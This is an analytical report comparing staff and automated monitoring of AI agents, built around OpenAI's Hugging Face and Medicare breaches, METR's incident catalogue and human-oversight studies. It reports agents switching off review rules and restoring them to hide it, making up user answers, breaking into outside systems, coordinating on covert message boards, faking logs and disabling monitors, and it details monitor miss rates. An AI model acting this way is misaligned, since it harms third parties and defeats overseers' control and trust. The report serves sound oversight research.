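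Each behaviour had several pages of written criteria. To find overselling, the judge had to collect the agent's claims, look in the transcript for the evidence behind each one, and decide whether a reasonable user would be misled. To find evasion, it had to identify a check that applied to the work, find an act that weakened it, and confirm that the user had not given informed consent. A later correction did not excuse either behaviour. Cases counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for example if unreviewed code reached a live product.

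The researchers drafted the criteria with one AI model and revised them by hand. They tested the criteria on 100 random sessions, checked the cases marked severe, and compared the verdicts with a small human-labelled set. They then had a model from a different developer generate the strongest argument it could against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the criteria again.

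They found severe evasion in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Some of the evasion would have been hard to notice from outside. One agent switched off the rule that required a colleague's approval, merged its code into the main version, and switched the rule back on, so anyone who checked the settings afterwards would have found them in order.

Sometimes the user did notice. In another session, a faulty tool returned blank answers to all 16 of the agent's questions. The agent made up the user's answers and filed them as decisions for other agents to follow. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

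The rates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The checks focused on false alarms among severe cases, so they provide little evidence of how many cases the judges missed. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion, possibly because that user had written explicit rules about review, which gave the agents more rules to break. The developers in SWE-chat are also early adopters. The researchers chose not to measure laziness because it is hard to prove from a transcript that an agent neglected something.

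If the true rate is close to 2%, though, false alarms are much less of a problem than in the example of 10 million sessions, where only one session in 10,000 was bad. At a 2% rate, about 95% of the sessions flagged by the same monitor (90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate) would be bad.

### Whether AI judges agree with experts

Raw agreement is a poor measure when failures are rare. If one session in 100 is bad, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts 99% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *c* is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for the judge that passes everything and 1 for perfect agreement.

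On questions with clear written criteria, AI judges agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators check whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The AI judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared an AI judge with the majority view of four experts and found kappas from 0.51 to 0.73, depending on the kind of fault.

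Automated judges agree less often with human annotators when a question needs an overall judgement. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 200 cases of coding agents at work. The best judge matched the majority of annotators in 92.5% to 96.5% of cases on concrete questions, such as whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its environment. It matched them in only 72% of cases on whether the agent had met the task's objective, because it had to follow every action through a long log and work out their combined effect. Agreement also depended on the model used as the judge. On whether an agent had wasted computing resources, one judge scored only 48%, while the other two scored above 93%.

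*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found even weaker agreement on expert preferences. Its best judge agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time (kappa 0.44). The judges were stricter than the experts about whether an answer met particular criteria, which in a monitor would mean more false alarms.

An AI judge can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated strongly with those of 50 human raters (0.84). But the criteria the judge and the raters chose to justify failing scores had an overlap of only 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. A reviewer who used the judge's stated reasons to decide what to fix could easily fix the wrong thing.

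Samples this small can't show whether a judge's false-alarm rate is low enough for a large deployer. A judge that wrongly flags one sound session in 200 would look excellent in a test of 200 such sessions, with about one false alarm, but would raise about 50,000 across 10 million. Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions is much closer to what is needed.

### OpenAI's test on the Hugging Face transcripts

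OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an approval system called auto-review, in which another model checks any command that needs elevated permissions before it runs and either blocks it or asks the user. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running without auto-review. OpenAI later ran it on transcripts from the incident and found, in what the company calls preliminary experiments, that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. The company also says the monitor it now uses on models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

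Both claims are plausible, but hindsight makes them much weaker than they sound. OpenAI already knew that the transcripts contained dangerous actions, so the auto-review test measures recall on known cases but doesn't measure false alarms. OpenAI doesn't report how many transcripts it used or what share "most" refers to. It had also revised and expanded its reasoning monitor after the incident, so the monitor should do well on the event that showed its designers what to look for.

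A replay also can't show what the agents would have done after a block. They had spent days finding new routes around restrictions and might have found one that auto-review missed, or an early block might have ended the incident. Paging the security team might not have stopped the agents either. When an ordinary security tool raised an alert in June, the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

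A fairer test uses cases that the designers haven't seen. Anthropic commissioned one from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which planted attacks in real coding transcripts and shared some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier, Apollo tested it on a separate set it had withheld. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were synthetic and unusually malicious, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use, but the results are evidence that the classifier improved on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen.

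OpenAI's account also shows that a monitor covers only the systems people have connected it to. The company had been monitoring models' reasoning for some time, but mainly where its own staff used them for coding. It paid much less attention to the research systems where the incident took place.

### Criteria written in advance

Supporters of staff detection can accept all of this and still object that monitors check only for behaviour someone has described. Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that current systems are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, coordination visible only across a group of agents, and unintended uses of authorised tools. Actions that each meet the criteria may still fail them when taken together.

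One reply is to write broader criteria, which can catch actions that nobody listed. Arora would treat any attempt to get around a refusal as a red flag, whatever the agent is trying to reach. Anthropic's classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

But broad rules are harder to apply. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, Do and colleagues found that judges do well on concrete checks but worse at assessing what the user wanted overall.

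*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of the classifier on ambiguous requests, found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic had, partly because some file edits never reach the classifier. BestHub's summary of that evaluation, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gives the miss rate as 81% overall and 70% among actions the classifier checked. These figures don't describe ordinary use, because the requests were deliberately ambiguous, but they suggest that the classifier's accuracy depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want.

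The other reply is that once a person has described a failure, software can go back through old records and find every earlier instance. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of past transcripts and learned that cheating and unauthorised probing had increased while it was training the models involved. Employees could not have established that from memory or by reading the transcripts themselves. Someone still had to describe the problem first, however, and in this case did so after the harm had occurred.

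### Too many alerts

The monitor in the example raises nearly 11,000 alerts a year, or about 30 a day, which a small team can manage. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 10 million sessions would produce about 40,000 false alarms. A busy agent may also take hundreds of actions in a session, any of which could trigger a false alarm.

Deployers can reduce the number of alerts people have to review by sending them only the severe cases, or by letting the agent handle most false alarms itself. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to proceed, so most false alarms lead to one retry and don't need a person's attention. Sometimes the agent asks the user for permission instead, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

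Where a person does have to judge each alert, the experiment with 1,053 testers is evidence against monitors as well as for them. The testers approved dangerous commands because nearly everything else they had seen was harmless. Someone reviewing alerts of which only 8% are correct may likewise start to dismiss them by habit. Monitors would still have the advantage, because staff see so few bad sessions, but the organisation would learn of fewer than the monitor's measured recall suggests.

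### Errors that a monitor and an agent share

A monitor may fail in the same cases as the agent it monitors. If both are versions of the same model, they may misread the same instruction, and the monitor will then approve the agent's mistake.

The little evidence on whether models from the same developer share blind spots is mildly reassuring. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) used two Claude models to label messages and compared them with judges from four other developers. The two Claude judges agreed with each other no more than with the other judges. *Pressure Reveals Character* found negligible bias when Claude judged other Claude models. However, both results are averages over many cases, and two models could agree at an ordinary rate overall but still share one dangerous blind spot. To find out, researchers would need to collect one model's real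 mistakes and check whether models from the same developer miss them more often than other judges do.

An agent can also mislead a monitor through what it writes. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input so that a persuasive excuse can't affect the result. When it put them back, along with the results of commands, the classifier became worse at catching overstepping. But without the explanations, the classifier can't use the agent's reasoning as evidence, so a deployer may want a separate monitor that reads it.

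Agents that tampered with their activity records would defeat both staff and automated monitors. The Indian Express reports that roughly one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to alter these records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. That result depended on how OpenAI stored its logs, so an organisation that lets agents write to their own logs can't count on it.

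A second monitor from a different developer should reduce the risk of shared blind spots, provided that it reads the same transcripts as the first. In the study of the 8,600 sessions, a second developer's model rechecked only the cases that the first model had marked severe, so it could remove false alarms but could not find anything the first had missed.

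## The case that acting on a warning matters more than who raises it

The third position is that organisations usually get some warning but then misinterpret it or fail to stop the system, so it matters little whether a person or a program raised the alarm. OpenAI launched the April 2025 GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, and supporters of this position would expect much the same result if software had raised the doubts.

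A little arithmetic makes the claim more precise. Suppose an organisation receives a correct warning about a share *d* of its real problems and, once warned, stops a share *r* of them in time to matter. It then stops *d* × *r* of its problems. If *d* is 60% and *r* is 20%, that comes to 12%. Perfect detection would raise it to 20%, and perfect response would raise it to 60%. Swap the two values and detection has more to offer. So the third position amounts to a claim that *r* is usually the lower number. (The sum treats *d* and *r* as separate, which isn't quite right, since some warnings are much harder to ignore than others.)

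### Warnings before and after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Most of the warnings concerned Artifactory, an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. The agents had turned it into a message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its blog post of the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

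| Date | Who or what noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic check of a network for ways in | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
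| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after Artifactory had gone down the night before | Responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control, took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked |
| 7 July | No new warning | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer asking about its own data |
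| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by Artifactory accounts | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company | OpenAI compared findings with Hugging Face and linked the two incidents |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had three warnings, about 46, 14 and six days before the break-in began. One came from people and two came from software, and OpenAI did not fully understand any of them.

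According to OpenAI, the responders on 27 June correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a way to move around the network. The on-call staff then advised letting the run continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but scanning a network may have looked like normal behaviour for an agent in a hacking test.

A week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage were not aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. But the internal team had seen the board in May and the on-call responders had identified it in June, so the company already had the information those leaders needed.

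OpenAI acted quickly on the 5 July alert, but it treated the problem as a software flaw. The flaw was real, and OpenAI reported it to the software's maker the next day, but it did not address the agents' habit of looking for such flaws. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route, and that day they set up a new message board. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board by the end of 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

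The May observation may have been the most valuable of the three. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when agents had the first message board and unintended internet access. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. If OpenAI had acted in May, it might have changed what the model learned. By July, the model had already learned to exploit its environment, so an alert could at best have stopped it.

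The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. The alert was correct and responders investigated it the same day, but the agents still had several hours to extend their access.

OpenAI didn't yet know that it was looking at the Hugging Face attack. People at the two companies made the link by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and one of OpenAI's server names had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.

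The account of the May and June warnings relies on OpenAI's word. METR's investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concentrated on 7 to 13 July and didn't cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also doesn't say how many other odd observations and alerts its staff let pass without harm in those weeks. If there were hundreds, the advice on 27 June may have been reasonable despite the outcome, but it's much harder to defend if there were only a few.

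### Deciding whether to stop

A responder has to weigh the harm from a needless pause against the harm from carrying on. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is correct, *L* the loss that stopping would prevent if it is, and *C* the loss that the pause would cause. Stopping is worthwhile on average if *pL* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C*/*L*.

Imprecise alerts can justify pausing an evaluation if the possible harm is large compared with the cost of pausing. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and the agents could do $5 million of damage. The responder should then stop the run if there is more than a 1% chance that the alert is correct. In the example of 10 million sessions, 8% of the monitor's alerts were correct, which is well above that threshold.

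The hard part is estimating *L*. If the on-call staff on 27 June thought the worst outcome was a spoiled test, they would have put *L* at a small fraction of the loss from an attack on another company. They could then have been quite sure what the agents were doing and still have advised against stopping.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts from the monitors that read its models' reasoning, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

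This rule might not have stopped the June run. The responders had confirmed the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false. But the alert came from a security tool, and someone would have had to rate it as severe. OpenAI is also writing a protocol that sets out which behaviours require escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may pause a system or approve its return. The protocol covers employees' observations as well as automated alerts, which is roughly what a supporter of the third position would ask for.

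A decision to stop also takes time to carry out. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work on the family of research models behind the attack had been shut down. They later found another version of the model still running, and shut it down on 29 July. The company is now building tools to find and halt evaluations by type of agent, workload or task, which suggests its responders had no quick way to do so in July.

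### How other cases in 2026 came to light

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to discover an earlier breach. The company had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, refused it some information, the agent got around the blocks and retrieved non-public files on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed at the time.

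Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order the documents later tabled in the Australian parliament. They show that the review covered billions of runs and that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August.

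OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later, describing the flaw and offering a briefing. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's cybersecurity team did not see it for almost 36 hours. The team confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and several national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

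These delays were risky even though the agent had finished long before. The flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it, so someone else could have used it during the weeks when OpenAI knew about it and the agency didn't. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in notifying the government. He said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

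On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. By OpenAI's account, a flag came about 15 minutes later, and the company stopped the run after about two and a half hours.

| Case | Time until OpenAI noticed | Time from notice to response |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | 29 days or more to tell the agency |
| Hugging Face attack | 8 days to the next alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | 5.5 hours from the alert to begin stopping runs |
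| September network incident | About 15 minutes | More than 2 hours to stop the run |

In the first two cases OpenAI took longer to notice the problem than to respond to it, although this comparison leaves out the warnings before the Hugging Face attack, which show the opposite pattern. In September it noticed quickly, and most of the delay came afterwards. The company had greatly expanded its monitoring by then, so faster detection may have made the response the slower step. A single incident is weak evidence for that, but two hours is a long time for an agent that can take hundreds of actions in a session.

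Anthropic's July disclosures are harder to interpret. On 30 July the company said that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. The announcement came about three months after that first breach, but it is unclear from the dates how much of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

A few prominent cases can't show what usually happens. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a larger collection, with 44 incidents in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

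METR found 18 of the 44 incidents in its own evaluations of models' abilities and 24 by having an AI agent search public documents. Of the public incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that took part in METR's risk assessment in February and March 2026 supplied the other two incidents anonymously.

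METR grades each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. At higher tiers, it subverts routine security or monitoring. At the top tier, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An AI model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

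In 25 of the incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and it concludes that "routine monitoring measures could catch all of them if applied".

This gives some support to the third position, because it suggests that the evidence is usually there for anyone who looks. But the condition "if applied" is a large concession to the other side. If nobody is monitoring a system, the organisation has a coverage problem and will receive no warning to act on.

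METR's conclusion is also about what the logs contain, and a monitor may not flag everything in them. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code was given the relevant actions and still missed 17% of the cases in which an agent had overstepped.

Logs may also become less reliable. In its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR found that agents had successfully faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its monitors read, unless those logs recorded the commands separately. The Korea Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* that in two cases in October 2026, agents disabled or weakened the systems meant to detect their misbehaviour.

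### The incidents that nobody caught

An incident can enter METR's catalogue only if somebody noticed and recorded it. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

This particularly affects the finding about logs. If 60 of 100 incidents leave clear evidence, and investigators catch 80% of those and 5% of the other 40, their catalogue will contain 48 incidents with clear evidence and two without. A reader would conclude that 96% of incidents leave clear evidence, when the true figure is 60%. If the other 40 had left no evidence at all, the figure in the catalogue would be 100%.

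Anyone who uses incident reviews to judge whether detection or response is weaker faces the same problem. Suppose an organisation has 100 real problems in a year. Staff or monitors catch 50 of them, and nobody notices the other 50. The organisation deals quickly with 40 of the problems caught and mishandles ten. Only those ten become serious enough for a public review, and each review finds an earlier warning that somebody ignored.

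The organisation detected half its problems and handled 80% of the ones it detected. The ten reviews left out the problems it missed, because nobody knew about them, and the problems it handled, because nothing much happened. Someone who read all ten would naturally conclude that the organisation detects problems well and responds badly.

Reviewers search weeks of records already knowing the outcome, and with enough records they will usually find something that looks like a warning. OpenAI's late-May observation was more specific, since it concerned the same kind of message board and forbidden internet access that agents used in July. The port sweep might have looked like a routine alert if nothing had followed.

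METR's collection is uneven in other ways, so its proportions shouldn't be read as rates. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and included the 18 it thought most interesting after a quick review. Nearly half of all the incidents in the collection come from Anthropic's system cards, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more about its models' misbehaviour than other companies do.

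Companies could reduce the problem by recording incidents before they know which will matter. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal for companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A full log would include the warnings that people handled well, but it would still miss anything that nobody noticed. To find that, a company has to search old transcripts without waiting for an alert, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach.

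### Replies from those who blame detection

The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that reasonable monitoring, including the kind OpenAI routinely applies to its customers' traffic, would have caught the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI largely agrees, since its monitors of models' reasoning weren't running on the evaluations behind the attack. OpenAI says it had concentrated on the work it considered highest-risk, which evidently didn't include a hacking test inside a closed environment.

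The company also accepts part of the blame for its response. Its blog post says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but its technical report says that they "could have", which the commentary calls too weak.

The Medicare case has prompted a similar reply from Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026) that the biggest lesson was how long OpenAI and the Australian government had taken to detect the breach. He argued that if such a well-resourced laboratory can't see its own agent probing someone else's system, other organisations should assume they can't either unless they monitor their agents' actions as they happen. Sharma works for a security company, but the dates support him. OpenAI's email came 84 days after the breach, and up to 55 of those days passed before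 OpenAI knew there was anything to report.

The Hugging Face warnings may also not be typical. The agents scanned a network, which set off a security tool, and used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. Quieter agents might have done neither. After OpenAI rebuilt the service, the new message board filled with tens of thousands of messages, but OpenAI's account mentions no alert until 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. An organisation that relied on responding well to the warnings it received would have had nothing to respond to in those days.

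A better monitor might also have produced a warning that was harder to dismiss. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token" (HF is Hugging Face). An on-call engineer reading that would have understood the possible harm at once, whereas a port sweep in a hacking test takes some interpretation. In the earlier arithmetic, better detection can raise *r* as well as *d*. Some of what looks like bad judgment in June may have been the result of poor information.

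That defence is weaker for the May observation. Six weeks early, the internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to, so it already had something close to a plain statement of the problem.

Earlier detection would also have given responders more time. The Next Web reports that much of the activity at Hugging Face took place within 13 hours, so a warning during the attack would have left little time to respond. OpenAI says its current monitor would have given a day's notice. With that much notice, even a response that took five and a half hours, as it did on 19 July, would probably have been fast enough to prevent the attack, provided responders chose to stop the runs.

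To find out which failure is more common, a company would need to take a random sample of its agents' past runs, search them for misbehaviour, and check whether anyone had raised a warning about each case and what happened to it. This would give estimates of *d* and *r*, though they would leave out any misbehaviour the search missed. OpenAI has already searched billions of runs, so it would mostly just need to match what it found against its alerts, incident tickets and staff messages.

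## Whether people recognise an AI system's errors when they look

People who check an AI system's work miss many of its errors, even when they know checking is their job. How many they miss varies widely between studies and seems to depend mostly on whether they have a way to judge the output without relying on the system itself.

### Faulty code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the other two, it passed the check but had a silent defect, such as breaking one of the written requirements. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

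Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply skipped the work.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
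| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26, plus 2 that participants fixed by another route |

One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance would not have returned to zero. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code.

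The 39% average is specific to this study's tasks and conditions. Participants caught 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of the defects in the hardest task, so a different choice of tasks could have produced a very different average. The stakes were also low, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

### Sensitivity and willingness to object

A reviewer can let an error through because she can't tell that the output is wrong, or because she has a doubt and doesn't act on it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people pick out signals from noise. It separates the two causes by using two figures. *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer objects to, and *F* is the share of right outputs that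 she objects to. Then:

- sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- response bias, *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones objects to both equally often, so her *d′* is 0. A reviewer's *c* is positive if she is reluctant to object and negative if she objects readily.

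Suppose a suspicious reviewer objects to 84% of wrong outputs and 50% of right ones, while a trusting colleague objects to 50% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones. The suspicious reviewer catches more errors, but both have a *d′* of 1, meaning they are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If their employer told the trusting reviewer to be more careful, she could catch as many errors as her colleague only by raising as many false alarms. To catch 84% of errors while objecting to only 16% of right outputs, she would need to get better at telling the two apart, raising her *d′* to 2.

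The programmers' 39% is a value of *H*, so it isn't enough on its own to tell the two causes apart. But in about half of the 71 cases the participant produced no evidence of the defect, and their high confidence suggests that they had no doubts to suppress. Low sensitivity is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the misses.

### Doctors and a tool that cited its sources

A study of doctors allows a rough calculation of both measures. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI tool that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer.

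The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, a large gain, but they usually ended up with a wrong answer when the tool was wrong. Based on the study's counts, CORA appears to have been wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those, or about a third. They had started with the right answer in 48 of the 92 and kept it in those 31. In the other 44, their first answer was also wrong, and they never corrected it.

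They also finished with a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. If they had accepted everything CORA told them, they would have scored 87.5%. This is a common pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (cited in Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026).

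That finding is about overall accuracy, but an organisation may want a reviewer for other reasons. The 31 answers that doctors rightly kept also show where the tool goes wrong, and a hospital that accepted every answer the tool gave would not have that evidence.

The doctors' opinions of the citations made a large difference. In the table, an objection means the doctor did not switch to the tool's answer.

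| Doctor's view of the citations | Objected when the tool was wrong (*H*) | Objected when the tool was right (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None supported the answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 66% (33 of 50) | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| At least one supported it | 35% (8 of 23) | 23% (28 of 121) | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| All cases | 65% (31 of 48) | 36% (61 of 171) | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The doctors rejected too much when they found the citations unconvincing and accepted too much when they found them convincing. These opposite biases cancel out, so the average response bias is zero. The doctors' sensitivity also seems to have been lower when they found the citations convincing, although the counts are small. The calculation is also rough because *H* comes from questions that the doctor had first answered correctly and *F* from questions the doctor had first got wrong.

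The citations may not have caused the difference. The doctors judged for themselves whether a citation supported CORA's answer, and someone already inclined to change their own answer may have read the source more generously. Deferring more to supported answers was also reasonable, because on the 192 questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% when they didn't. But this approach, though it works most of the time, failed on the errors that a reviewer is there to catch.

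### Information that the system lacked

The best evidence in favour of staff comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. For some high-risk families it also displayed a "mandatory" label, which meant the worker could decide against investigating only with a supervisor's approval.

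A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers saw some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it was too low and around 30% of the others. Their suspicions were usually sound, since after investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

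Workers were less good at recognising scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label and 57% of the cases given that label by mistake. When a score was inflated but not among the highest, they showed no clear tendency to discount it.

They had several advantages over the doctors in the CORA study. They had heard the call or had its details, which the tool did not use. They could look up the government records themselves, which still held the correct values where the tool's were wrong. They had done the job for years without a score, so they knew how to read the records.

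These advantages also limit what other deployers can learn from the study. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the tool would have calculated had it worked properly. When a tool works properly and still makes a bad prediction, the records may not contain a correct value for anyone to find.

The workers also seem to have corrected errors in individual cases without discovering their common cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found it if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, though they might equally have trusted the inputs and stopped looking at the records.

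People may also be able to correct a tool that is working as designed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that later research on the same tool found its recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. But in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving workers access to an algorithm reduced racial disproportion in investigations of low-risk children.

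The two results are compatible because the Allegheny research compared workers' decisions with what the tool alone would have decided, while the experiment compared workers who had a tool with workers who didn't. People and tools may each correct some of the other's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who compared decisions before and after the Allegheny tool was introduced, found little change in racial disparities.

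### Explanations and activity logs

One way to help a reviewer who lacks outside information is to have the system explain its predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. Clinicians in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

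Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline when they used an ordinary model with explanations. It fell 11.3 points below baseline when they used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and adding explanations did not restore it.

An explanation can help a reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. If it is about equally convincing either way, it makes her more willing to accept any answer, so she objects to fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. The citations in the dermatology study were more useful because the answers they supported were more likely to be correct, but they still made the remaining errors harder to reject.

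Agents produce much longer explanations, in logs that describe each step. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lets its user watch, intervene and review a record of what it did. In the first of three small studies, 12 employees of a large technology firm gave it tasks such as ordering a pizza or comparing the cost of aquarium tickets. The person and the agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, excluding those that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

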